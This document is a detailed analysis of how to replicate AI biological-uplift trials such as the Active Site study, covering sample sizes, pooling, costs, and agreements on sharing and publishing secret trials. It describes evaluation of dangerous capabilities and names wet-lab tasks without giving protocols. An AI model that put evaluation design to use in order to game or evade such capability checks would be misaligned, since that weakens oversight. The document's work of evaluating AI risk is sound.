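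| A mistaken assumption shared by the whole field | Unlikely to find it | Repeats it | Finds it only if a team deliberately drops the assumption |

Most of these errors need different checks, so it makes more sense to run several kinds of check in sequence than to commit to one. A reanalysis should normally come first, because there is little point in repeating a trial if its records would show that the result was wrong. A different team could then rerun the original design once, and later teams could use new designs aimed at the features critics doubt most.

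Including one exact rerun among five trials reduces accuracy very little. With the standard deviations used earlier, two trials of the original design and three with new, independent designs would leave an error of 0.35, compared with 0.33 for five different designs and 0.49 for five trials of the same design. The rerun gives the teams one comparison in which a change of design cannot explain a difference in results.

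A single rerun of a very noisy trial proves little, however. With Active Site's level of noise, the risk ratios from two trials of the same design would typically differ by a factor of about 2.4. If a second team got a risk ratio of 1.9 for the core sequence, where Active Site got 0.79, noise alone could explain the gap. The rerun would be much more informative about an endpoint with more successes, such as cell culture.

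Some trials aren't worth rerunning exactly. The Los Alamos researchers already believe their task was too easy for the control arm, and a second team that copied it would probably reach the same conclusion. That team would do better to change the task and keep the parts of the protocol that worked.

If there is money for only one more trial, the choice between an exact rerun and a new design should depend on the main doubt about the original. A rerun makes sense when a well-designed but small trial produced a surprising result. If experts doubt that the task resembles a real attacker's work, a new design is the better use of the money, even though a result that differs from the original will be harder to explain.

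### Rerunning a trial after the AI model has changed

An exact rerun requires the same AI model, because the model is the treatment being tested. For a second team, following Active Site's protocol today with current models would be like repeating a drug trial with a different drug. A higher success rate could come from the better models, from bad luck in the original trial or from more capable participants.

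Even if a new model doubled the true risk ratio, the second team would have little basis for attributing a higher result to the model. Doubling the ratio adds 0.69 on the log scale, but two trials with the same design, the same model and Active Site's level of noise would typically differ by 0.89 by chance.

METR had this problem when it followed up the trial in which AI had slowed experienced programmers down. With newer AI, returning programmers took an estimated 18 percent less time on tasks (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and newly recruited programmers took an estimated 4 percent less (interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by late 2025. But the pay and the mix of participants had also changed, so the two trials cannot show how much of the difference came from the newer AI.

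Kelly and colleagues recommend treating a single study's findings as information about one combination of model, task and user group. On that view, a rerun with a new model is a conceptual replication. It may still be more useful than an exact rerun, since a developer deciding whether to release a new model needs to know about that model.

A second team can repeat the original trial and also test the updated model if the developer still provides the old one. It would randomly assign participants to three arms: internet only, the old model and the new model. Comparing the old model with internet only repeats the original trial. Comparing the two models shows what the update changed, and differences between teams cannot distort this result because the same team tests both models on similar people. The internet and people's experience with AI will still have changed since the original trial,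 so the repeat becomes less exact the longer the second team waits.

In the cleanest exact rerun, two teams would run the same protocol on the same frozen model at the same time. If the second team starts a year later and can get only newer models, it loses most of the benefit of copying the old design. It might as well correct the design's known faults and include an anchor task used in both trials so that readers can still compare them.

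## How many participants, how much money and how much time a rerun needs

A second team that copied Active Site's sample size would repeat the trial's main weakness. Active Site planned for about 75 people per arm because it expected 18.8 percent of the control arm and 40.4 percent of the AI arm to complete the core sequence. At those rates, the trial would have had a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference (its statistical power), but only about 6 percent of participants completed the sequence.

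Most of the error came from two of the three core tasks, DNA assembly and virus production. Hong and colleagues had assumed that, without AI, 53 percent of people would succeed at cell culture, 58.5 percent at DNA assembly and 42 percent at virus production. The actual rates were 55, 18 and 12 percent. Experts and experienced forecasters in a separate survey were also too optimistic, predicting that 12 percent of the control arm and 27 percent of the AI arm would complete the sequence. Even at those rates, the trial would have needed about 116 people per arm for the same power.

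Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the control arm's actual success rate of 6.6 percent, the trial had about 36 percent power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73 percent power to detect an odds ratio of 3. Those odds ratios correspond to success rates of about 12 and 17 percent in the AI arm. If AI had nearly doubled novices' success rate, the trial would probably have missed it.

### Sample sizes for a rerun

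For a pass-or-fail endpoint, the usual approximate formula for the number of people in each arm is:

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the success rates expected in the control arm and the AI arm. The value of a depends on the significance threshold (1.96 for a two-sided test at 5 percent), and b depends on the power (0.84 for 80 percent). Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between p₁ and p₂, halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

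Suppose a rerun has to detect a doubling from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. Then (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 7.85, the term in square brackets is 0.176 and the squared difference is 0.00436. The result is 317.5, so the team needs 318 people per arm, or 636 in all, more than four times as many as Active Site recruited. Fisher's exact test, which Active Site used, is more conservative and would require closer to 350 per arm.

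| Endpoint and effect to detect | Without AI | With AI | People per arm, 5% threshold | People per arm, 0.5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, doubling | 6.6% | 13.2% | 318 | 539 |
| Core sequence, 15-point rise | 6.6% | 21.6% | 81 | 137 |
| Core sequence, fivefold rise | 6.6% | 33% | 32 | 55 |
| Cell culture, gain that Active Site observed | 55.3% | 68.8% | 197 | 334 |

All these figures assume 80 percent power and a two-sided test. Active Site used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from AI and needs about a fifth fewer people. A rerun should probably use a two-sided test, because the AI group in the original trial did slightly worse on the core sequence.

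The last column uses the threshold of 0.005 that Kelly and colleagues recommend for new claims about AI's effects. They allow a looser threshold for direct replications, so a team that copies the original trial and its models could plan for 318 people per arm. A team that tests a new model is arguably making a new claim and would need 539.

The cell culture figure is probably too low. Effects often shrink when someone repeats a study, and if the true gain were half of what Active Site observed, a rerun would need about 820 people per arm.

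Someone also has to decide how large an effect the rerun should be able to detect. METR gives a rise of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would matter for policy. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A rerun designed to detect only a fivefold uplift would need just 32 people per arm, but it would have only about a 14 percent chance of detecting a twofold uplift. The forecast is also an opinion about something nobody has observed, so it is weak support for ignoring smaller effects.

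The control group's success rate is uncertain. Five successes among 76 people are compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 14 percent. Detecting a doubling could take about 750 people per arm if the rate is 3 percent, or about 130 if it is 14 percent. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an employee of an AI company says that AI agents could stand in for people in pilots. Agents might be a cheap way to find a badly worded task, but they can't show how often a novice will contaminate a dish of cells. A more reliable precaution is to count successes halfway through, without looking at which arm they came from, and to recruit more people if there are fewer successes than expected.

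Trials that score written plans need fewer people, but still far more than developers have used. Kelly and colleagues suggest planning for a difference of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when the likely effect is unknown. That takes about 100 to 175 people per arm at the 5 percent significance threshold. A trial with ten people per arm can reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more. The arms in Anthropic's protocol trial of Mythos Preview had 12, 10 and 6 people.

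### Why two null results do not confirm each other

Even if AI doubles novices' success rate, Active Site's trial and a repeat of the same size could both find no significant difference, which many readers would call a successful replication. Suppose AI raises the rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. With 76 people per arm and a two-sided test, each trial has about a 72 percent chance of missing the effect. The chance that both miss it is 0.72 × 0.72, or about 52 percent.

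To show that AI makes little difference, a team needs an equivalence test. The team sets a margin in advance, which is the largest difference it would treat as unimportant, then checks whether the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside that margin. For the core sequence, Active Site's counts give an interval from about 8 percentage points worse with AI to 5 points better. The trial would have passed with a margin of 10 points but narrowly failed with a margin of 5. Its data are fair evidence that mid-2025 models did not raise completion by 15 points among people like its participants.

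If AI truly makes no difference, a rerun would need about 106 people per arm for an 80 percent chance of passing with a 10-point margin, and about 423 with a 5-point margin. A developer deciding on safeguards may only want to rule out a large benefit, not find out whether AI made novices worse. Testing only for a large benefit reduces the numbers per arm to about 77 and 305.

A trial can pass an equivalence test simply because the task was too hard for everyone. If nobody in either arm finished, the difference in success rates would be zero and its interval narrow. The problem shows up in the risk ratio, because when few people succeed without AI, a gain of a few percentage points is a large multiple. Active Site's interval for the ratio extends to 2.62 for this reason. A team that claims equivalence should report both the difference and the ratio, and preferably test an endpoint that a reasonable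 share of the control arm can reach.

It is also hard to establish that results differ between two sites. Kelly and colleagues note that testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times as many people as testing for the effect itself. The same applies to sites. If detecting a doubling takes 318 people per arm, detecting that AI doubles success at one site and has no effect at the other takes roughly 1,270 per arm across both sites.

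### Pooling results from several sites

Four sites, each with 80 people per arm, could detect a doubling of the success rate by pooling their results, although no single site could. Pooling also keeps teams from reading too much into small differences. Suppose a second site has 10 successes among 77 people with AI and 5 among 76 without. Its risk ratio would be 1.97, against Active Site's 0.79, and the two results would look contradictory. Together, the sites would have 14 successes among 154 people with AI and 10 among 152 without. The combined ratio would be 1.38, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.6 to 3, and chance could easily explain the gap between the sites.

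Adding up the counts works here because both sites divided their participants almost evenly. If one site had an easier laboratory and also put most of its people in the AI arm, the total would show uplift even if AI had no effect. It is safer to calculate the risk ratio within each site and then average the ratios on a log scale, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Pooling four trials as noisy as Active Site's would reduce the ratio of the interval's upper end to its lower end from 11 to about 3.3, but it would not correct any fault in a design the trials shared.

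Pooling suits secret trials, because each team has to reveal only four numbers per endpoint, the successes and participants in each arm.

The teams should agree beforehand how many sites will take part and when they will analyse the results. If they test the data after each of five equal batches and stop at the first P value below 0.05, the chance of a false positive rises from 5 to about 14 percent. Medical trials avoid this by setting a stricter threshold for each early analysis.

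### Money, staff and time

METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. It puts the cost of creating two biology benchmarks at $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Benchmarks are cheaper to rerun than trials, but METR points out that models now beat experts on most benchmarks within months, so they may not stay useful for long.

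METR says most of the costs are fixed, so the cost of a rerun would rise more slowly than the number of participants. METR gives no breakdown, but if half the cost were fixed and the rest rose in proportion to the number of participants, a rerun with 636 people would cost about $4.9 million, compared with $7.9 million if the whole cost rose in proportion. A second team could also reuse Active Site's published plans and code. The need for laboratory space would still grow with the number of participants. Active Site fitted 153 people into a morning and an afternoon session, so 636 people would need more than four eight-week rounds in the same laboratory, or several laboratories working at once.

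Staff are scarcer than money, according to METR. Four people worked on the trial for over a year, designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethics approval and recruiting participants before the eight weeks of sessions began. The estimate comes from someone who helped run the trial and wants more people to join the field, but it fits the Los Alamos researchers' experience that even small studies take months. METR expects later trials to be quicker, but says teams will still need good people to teach novices how to use new models and to find the wrong advice in hundreds of pages of conversation. If only a few people can do this work, two supposedly independent teams may hire from the same group.

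Developers released four new frontier models while the Active Site trial was running. METR therefore doesn't expect a trial before every release. It proposes running trials about twice a year at first and more often later, and using benchmarks for the releases in between. AI companies could fund these trials jointly, or government AI institutes could run them.

METR limits the proposal to releases that a developer can partly reverse. If a trial finds uplift in a model that runs on the company's own servers, the company can still tighten its safeguards a few months late, but it can't recall a model once anyone can download the weights. METR also mentions a continuous trial, which would keep recruiting people as new models appear and would need the same stricter thresholds for repeated testing.

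*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* suggests that a consortium instead run one or more large trials, find out exactly where AI helps, and build a benchmark around those points that researchers could run on every later model. This would be much cheaper than two trials a year. But a benchmark based on the strengths and mistakes of one generation of models could go out of date quickly, since newer models have already stopped making several of the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues identified.

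### Getting more information from each participant

Few organisations will recruit 636 novices. One way to learn more from a smaller trial is to measure intermediate steps. Active Site explains that when only about 6 percent of people succeed, one or two lucky participants can swing the result, and that differences are easier to detect on tasks where about half succeed. If AI doubles the odds of success, then by the formula, detecting this takes 400 people per arm when the control group's success rate is 6.6 percent, but only 134 when it is 50 percent.

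The Los Alamos researchers instead recommend a task that almost nobody in the control arm can finish. That would be right if AI added the same number of percentage points to every task, because a 15-point gain takes about 51 people per arm to detect if it starts from 1 percent and 171 if it starts from 42.5 percent. But Active Site's results fit its own advice better. The AI arm gained 14 points in cell culture, where about half the control arm succeeded, and 6 points or fewer on the three harder tasks.

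Progress through the steps is an imperfect substitute for finishing. In DNA assembly, the AI arm was ahead at every step except the last. Hong and colleagues modelled partial progress by assuming that AI changes the odds equally at every step, so their model could turn an early lead into a misleading prediction about who finishes. A rerun should report final completion separately, even if few participants finish.

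Another option is to split the procedure into independent parts, so that people who fail the first part still attempt the second with materials staff have prepared. In the Los Alamos pilot, only four of the ten participants reached the third day on their first attempt. With a split design, all ten would have tried that day's work. Splitting also keeps the arms comparable. Without a split, if AI helps weaker participants get through the first part, the AI arm will have more weak participants in the second.

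Splitting the tasks makes it harder to estimate how many people could do the whole job. Multiplying the control arm's success rates at Active Site's three core tasks gives 1.2 percent, but 6.6 percent of that arm completed all three. The figures differ partly because people who are good at one task tend to be good at the others, and partly because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. A team that splits its tasks could ask a small group to do the whole procedure as a check.

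Giving each person more tasks also helps, but less than recruiting more people to do one task each. If results on different tasks have a correlation of 0.3 within each person, 385 results from 77 people doing five tasks each carry about as much information as 175 results from separate people. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes ten people who answered questions for two months, and the limit is strong for a group that small. Thousands of answers could show precisely how those ten people performed but still leave much doubt about how others would perform.

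Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a Bayesian analysis. This narrowed the interval for the core sequence about as much as quadrupling the number of participants would have, provided AI's effects on the tasks are related. When they tried other versions of the model, the pooled estimates stayed similar but the estimates for individual tasks changed. A second team could also use Active Site's result as the starting point for its own analysis. It should first publish an estimate from its own data alone, because starting from Active Site's result would itself make the two trials agree more.

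Finally, several models can share one control arm. Testing three models in separate trials with 81 people per arm takes 486 people, while three AI arms and one shared control arm take 324. However, an unusually weak control arm would make all three models look more helpful, so a team that expects to rely on the comparison should make the control arm larger than the others. METR says that adding a model is straightforward once a team has recruited its participants. That is true if everyone in the AI arm can choose among the models, as at Active Site, but the trial then measures the models together, and estimating each model's effect requires a separate group of people for each one.

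### Describing how AI helps, or measuring how much

The Los Alamos researchers reject much of this arithmetic because they want uplift studies to record participants' mistakes in detail instead of pursuing statistical significance. They consider observations of how people use the AI as important as the counts. They think uplift studies don't need to produce a single unambiguous answer, because nobody currently uses them to make go-or-no-go decisions.

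Observation can reveal things that a significance test would miss. ChatGPT's instructions referred to a red button that didn't exist, which showed the researchers that equipment was a weak point in the AI's help. They suggest that developers could use this weakness by having models refuse to give specific instructions for common laboratory equipment. Rodriguez and colleagues needed the participants' conversations and notebooks to discover how much bad advice had contributed to Active Site's null result. They also found that 2026 models cope better with badly written prompts, which is a reason to expect a larger effect in a rerun. Cutting the sample size on that basis would be risky, since Active Site's own plan failed because it expected too large an effect.

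A descriptive study still needs enough participants. The Los Alamos researchers suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the number of people in the AI arm should be about 1 divided by the probability that an attacker would give up after a failure. If that probability is 1 percent, the arm needs 100 people, which they say is enough to detect uplift that occurs about 1 percent of the time. But a group of 100 has a 37 percent chance of including no case of something that happens 1 percent of the time. A 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case takes about 300 people. With five people in the AI arm, as in the pilot, a mistake that nobody made could still affect up to 45 percent of users.

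In 2025, the results of a novice trial contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, so the claim that nobody uses these studies for decisions was already doubtful when the paper appeared that December. A developer deciding whether a model crosses a threshold needs to know roughly how much the model helps and how far the estimate could be wrong.

It does not need a verdict of "significant" or "not significant" for that. The Los Alamos researchers have a point here, and Kelly and colleagues also advise against treating P values as pass or fail. They want teams to decide in advance what size of effect would matter in practice, report the estimate with its interval, and collect chat logs, recordings and interviews that help explain it.

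Even the Los Alamos pilot can produce an estimate of AI's effect. Counting both attempts, three of five people with AI and two of five without it made the protein. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 32 points worse with AI to 60 points better. A developer could see from that interval that the pilot cannot settle a decision about a threshold. The notes on participants' mistakes would be more useful to the people designing safeguards, but the developer could not learn from them how common those mistakes are.

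## Agreements for sharing a secret trial between companies and governments

To repeat a secret trial, a second team needs the protocol, the grading rubric and usually the same AI model. The first team will want a contract that limits who sees this material and what happens to the results. No publicly known agreement provides for repeating an uplift trial, but several cover part of what a second team would need.

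### What members of the Frontier Model Forum can share

In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that helped fund the Active Site trial, signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks from advanced AI. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, members can share only with one another, and only three kinds of information: weaknesses in their models, such as ways round the safeguards; attempts to steal or tamper with a model; and "capabilities of concern", which include help with biological weapons.

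The result of an uplift trial probably belongs in the last category, since it measures such a capability. The protocol and rubric are harder to classify. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of shared information, including informing safety evaluations, such as benchmarks and expert probing, and research that makes independent evaluations possible. A company that received a rival's rubric could therefore probably use it to design or grade its own trial. The published categories don't mention uplift trials or participants' records. The agreement is also voluntary, so a company can decline to share its rubric.

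Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI take part in the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement. In February 2026 the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that the companies had exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), and that the Forum had used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets for biological and cyber prompts that have both harmless and harmful uses. This is the closest public precedent for rivals sharing a rubric, although the only account of how well it works comes from the Forum. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment on an online forum, points out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders don't know whether or how the Forum would enforce it.

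The agreement does not include governments. The Forum planned to try sharing with other AI companies first and to explore what it could appropriately share with governments. For now, a company that wanted a government institute to repeat its trial would need a separate contract.

### Reporting tiers for biological evaluations

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) divides information about a biological evaluation into three tiers, according to who should see it: the public, trusted networks, and the few parties responsible for dealing with the risk. Trusted networks can include government agencies, other AI developers, contractors and selected researchers, so a second team at a rival company could qualify.

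For an uplift trial, the public tier covers the research question, the general design, the participants' expertise, the main findings and the study's limitations. It normally also includes the model's name and the method of analysis. The Forum recommends sharing the detailed methods of uplift studies only within trusted networks or keeping them private, so the developer decides whether a second team may see the protocol.

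A rubric could fall into either restricted tier. The second tier covers methods and datasets that are too hazardous or commercially valuable to publish, and the third covers private datasets used in evaluations. Under a footnote to the third tier, evaluators may consider sharing such datasets through trusted networks such as the Forum. Participants' individual results, notebooks and chat logs don't clearly belong in any tier, although they are the records most needed for a reanalysis.

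Several of the recommendations depend on the trial's result. The Forum reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability, so that outsiders can check the claim. If the trial shows that the model has crossed a threshold, researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. There is a good safety reason for this, but it complicates replication. A company that waits for the result before deciding who may see the protocol can invite checks of some results and avoid checks of others. A replication agreement should settle access before the trial starts, with an exception for specific hazards that the trial reveals.

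### Government testing agreements

The US government's AI testing centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It made agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026.

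The new agreements cover tests before and after a model's release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that developers may supply models with reduced or no safeguards. JBizNews' *U.S. Government Expands AI Safety Testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* adds that testing can take place in classified environments, with evaluators from across the federal government. An outside team would find it very hard to get access to such models any other way, so these agreements could provide one of the main things a rerun needs.

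It is unclear whether the new agreements also let CAISI see a company's own trial protocols or participants' data. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department removed details of the agreements from its website in May, without explanation.

The public also hears less about the centre's results than it used to. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on the models it reviewed while it implemented an executive order. By the end of June, a Republican senator was asking for the reports to resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In early November the centre still had no permanent leader and was not publishing its research, according to ABC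 News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models in August, but it was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

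The pause has not stopped all public work. In October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported on a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI produced with the centre. NIST is also inviting comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating uplift. The parties to a contract could adopt the final version's definitions instead of negotiating their own.

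The British government has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These memoranda mainly state what the parties intend to do, so AISI still depends on companies being willing to provide a model or a protocol. The US centre and AISI also have a memorandum on sharing research and model testing, but there is no public evidence that either has given the other the records of an uplift trial.

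In October 2026 the British government announced a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million of public money. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), its first tasks are to detect biological threats early and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million between them, in credits, model access and technical support instead of cash (Stan, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). The lab could eventually be a good place to repeat bench trials, since it will have biologists and access to several companies' models. But uplift trials are not among its first tasks, and the announcement named no director, site or start date.

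| Arrangement | Protocol and rubric | Participants' records | Model without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum's sharing agreement | Possibly, as information about a capability of concern | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Forum's reporting tiers (guidance only) | Outline public; details for trusted networks or private | Expertise and overall results public; individual records not mentioned | Not covered |
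| US centre's agreements with developers | No public terms | No public terms | Yes, if the developer agrees |
| US–UK memorandum | Research in general; uplift trials not mentioned | Not mentioned | Model testing in general |

### What happens when several institutes test the same model

In late 2024, the US and UK institutes published joint assessments of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before release. Both assessments included biology, but neither reported an uplift trial. Each institute ran its own set of tests. This let them test more than either could have alone, but it did not show whether one institute would have got the same results as the other on the same tests.

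An international network of government institutes has come closer to replication. In its joint exercises, institutes from several countries ran the same tests on the same models. For one exercise, they translated a shared set of safety prompts into several languages and had both people and a language model grade the answers. The models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the language model's grades did not always match the human ones.

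An uplift trial would be harder to coordinate, because each institute would also have to recruit participants and run a control arm. It would also have the same grading problem. Even if a British team and a Japanese team used the same rubric, their results might differ because of the translation or the graders, so each team should regrade a sample of the other's plans.

Concern about biological misuse has not yet led to a public scheme for shared trials. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that technology companies were scrambling to reduce the threat of AI-assisted bioterrorism. Chivers (2026) summarises that report in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* and mentions no plan for companies to repeat one another's tests.

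### What the law requires

The main laws on advanced AI don't require developers to let a second team repeat their evaluations. According to Paskov and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate their models, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require public reports on evaluations.

Under SB 53, large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and disclose how involved outside evaluators were. They may redact trade secrets and details that could endanger the public, but they must explain why and keep the unredacted information for five years. This requirement helps preserve what the company told the public, but it doesn't oblige the company to keep every participant's notebook.

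The version of the New York law that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep records of their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to California's law, which has no such requirement.

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate the most capable general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and officials must protect confidential information. The EU's code of practice for these models lists human uplift studies as a possible evaluation method. The AI Office could in principle order a check that a company did not want, but it would still have to find a team able to run an uplift trial.

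### Who holds the material and who sees it

A replication contract first has to specify where the hazardous material stays. The first team can keep it and let the second team's staff read it on site, or both teams can leave it with a third party (escrow). Sending the second team a full copy is simpler but creates another place where the material could leak.

Most members of the second team don't need to see the whole protocol. Recruiters need the eligibility rules and the consent form, and laboratory staff need the tasks and the list of supplies. Only the graders need the rubric. The statistician needs the results, with the arms labelled A and B until the analysis is finished. Dividing access this way also supports blinding. However, someone who sees only one part may not notice that the rubric gives credit for a step the task doesn't require, so at least one senior person on each side should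 read the whole protocol.

If a US agency helps run a trial and classifies the results, company staff without a clearance might be unable to read what the trial found about their own model. A team in another country might lose access even if its members hold clearances at home. The contract should therefore name the people who will have access and specify which parts the government expects to classify. The parties could also keep the main trial unclassified by choosing a harmless stand-in task, as Active Site did, and put any discussion of real weapons in a separate classified annex.

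Export rules can apply to information that isn't classified. US law can treat showing controlled technical information to a foreign national as an export, even inside an American laboratory. The rules generally exempt published information and research that scientists intend to publish freely, but a team that keeps its protocol secret may be unable to use those exemptions. An American company working with AISI would need an export lawyer to read the protocol before anyone sent it, and the lawyer would need permission to see it.

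### Participants' consent and access to the model

Participants in a trial must agree to what happens to their data. The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* said participants selected for the Active Site trial would go through a consent process overseen by an ethics board. If another team may check a trial, the consent form should say which kinds of organisation could receive the records and whether those records include chat logs or video. A participant who agreed to let a university laboratory read their notebook may not want a government agency to have their conversations with a chatbot.

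Removing names helps, but chat logs are hard to anonymise because people mention their courses, jobs and other personal details. If the original consent form did not allow sharing, the first team can ask participants for permission. Those who refuse may differ from those who agree, so the second team should compare the two groups' success rates before relying on the remaining records. The second team could also send its analysis code to the first team and receive only the totals, which might avoid sharing individual records.

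A trial can be rerun exactly only if the developer still supplies the original model. In a trial like Active Site's, which used models from three developers, any one of them could prevent an exact rerun by refusing. The contract for the first trial should therefore require each developer to keep its model available for reruns until a fixed date.

The model will usually run on the developer's computers, so the developer may be able to read the second team's conversations during the trial. It might then learn that the AI arm was doing well and prepare its objections early. The contract can bar the developer's staff from reading these logs until the analysis is finished, except for a small security group watching for actual misuse. To detect changes to the model, the second team can also send it the same harmless questions each day. Answers vary somewhat between attempts, but a marked change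 would suggest that someone had altered the model.

### A veto over publication

A developer may reasonably ask for the right to block publication, because an attacker could learn which model to use from even a short account of a successful trial. The developer may also refuse to take part if it has no control over what is published. But if it can block any result it dislikes, readers can't learn much from the results it allows.

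Suppose a developer's trial found no uplift, and outsiders think it equally likely that the trial was right or wrong. A replication has a 90 percent chance of agreeing with the trial if it was right, and a 40 percent chance if it was wrong, because small trials often miss real effects. One published replication that agrees then raises the probability that the original was right from 50 percent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4), or 69 percent.

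Suppose the developer can commission three replications in secret and publish only one that agrees. If the original trial was right, at least one will almost certainly agree. If it was wrong, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 percent. For readers who know about this arrangement, the published agreement raises the probability that the original trial was right to only 56 percent. If they knew that all three had agreed, it would be 92 percent.

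Announcing every replication before it starts would stop a developer from hiding the number of attempts. The developer could still block an unwelcome result, and outsiders might not be able to tell whether it was withheld for safety reasons instead. In the same example, suppose the developer announces one replication and would block any result that disagreed with the original. If it had no other reason to withhold a result, a missing result would leave a 14 percent chance that the original was right. If safety reviewers also withheld three in ten results regardless of the findings, that chance would be 34 percent.

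The Active Site trial had a publication review of this kind. The Forum announced that an independent advisory board of biosafety and national security experts would decide whether and when to release the results. Two of the funders had seats on the board, so it was not fully independent. The board approved the release of a null result, and nobody knows whether it would have acted as quickly on a result that alarmed the companies behind the Forum.

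A better clause would let safety reviewers remove hazardous details or delay publication, but not suppress the outcome. The parties would agree in advance on a short statement to publish in every case, giving the number of people and successes in each arm and whether the second result matched the first. If naming the model could guide attackers to it, the statement could leave out the name until the developer had improved the safeguards. The Forum's tiers include 12 months as an example of how long evaluators might keep a specific vulnerability private, and a contract could set a similar limit.

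The developer could comment on the draft and point out errors, but should have no vote on its release. METR's agreement for its assessment of Mythos 5.2 let Anthropic edit the published summary. A replication would need stricter terms, because under the same terms readers could not tell whether the company had removed a trade secret or softened a conclusion.

### Reporting a failed replication and settling disputes

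Publication is slow, so the contract should also require the second team to report a failed replication privately within a few weeks. The report should go to the first team and to anyone who used the original result to decide on safeguards, such as the developer's safety committee or a government institute.

The Forum's guidance warns that companies will limit what they share if joining an information-sharing scheme exposes them to regulatory reporting duties. This is a good reason to define the duty narrowly and in advance, but not to drop it. A company that relied on a trial's result when it left out a safeguard needs to know if that result doesn't hold up, and so does any official who relied on the company's assurance.

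The contract should also define a failed replication, or two companies could argue indefinitely about whether their results agree. It could set a margin within which differences count as unimportant, as in an equivalence test, and provide for three outcomes: the results match, they differ, or the data are inconclusive. Trials of the usual size will often be inconclusive, and the contract should not let either side report that as a match.

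Some disputes will be about method, such as whether the second team helped its participants too much, and others will be about whether a paragraph is too dangerous to publish. Ordinary courts are poorly suited to disputes over a weapons rubric. Before the trial begins, the parties should name a statistician to judge disputes about method and a biosecurity specialist to judge those about publication, and arrange any clearances the two experts need.

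The contract should also set a default for when the parties can't agree on what to publish. If the default is to publish nothing, a party that prefers that outcome has no reason to compromise. The contract could remove that advantage by requiring the agreed short statement to be published after, say, 90 days, along with any objections from either side.

### Competition law

The companies best equipped to check one another's trials are competitors, and competition law limits what competitors may tell one another and agree on. In the US the main rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union similarly prohibits such agreements but exempts those whose benefits to consumers outweigh the harm.

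Sharing a rubric or a table of pass rates seems unlikely to cause much trouble, because neither helps companies coordinate prices. Sharing a trial of an unreleased model is riskier, because a rival could learn from its records roughly when the model will come out and how capable it is, and might change its own plans in response. An agreement that no company will release a model until the others have approved its trial would be riskier still, since it would look like competitors jointly limiting what reaches the market.

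Companies can reduce these risks by assigning the trial to a separate group that doesn't work on products or pricing. They can wait until a model is public before sharing its trial records with a rival, and each company can decide independently how to respond to the result. A neutral contractor could also run the comparison and return only the conclusions.

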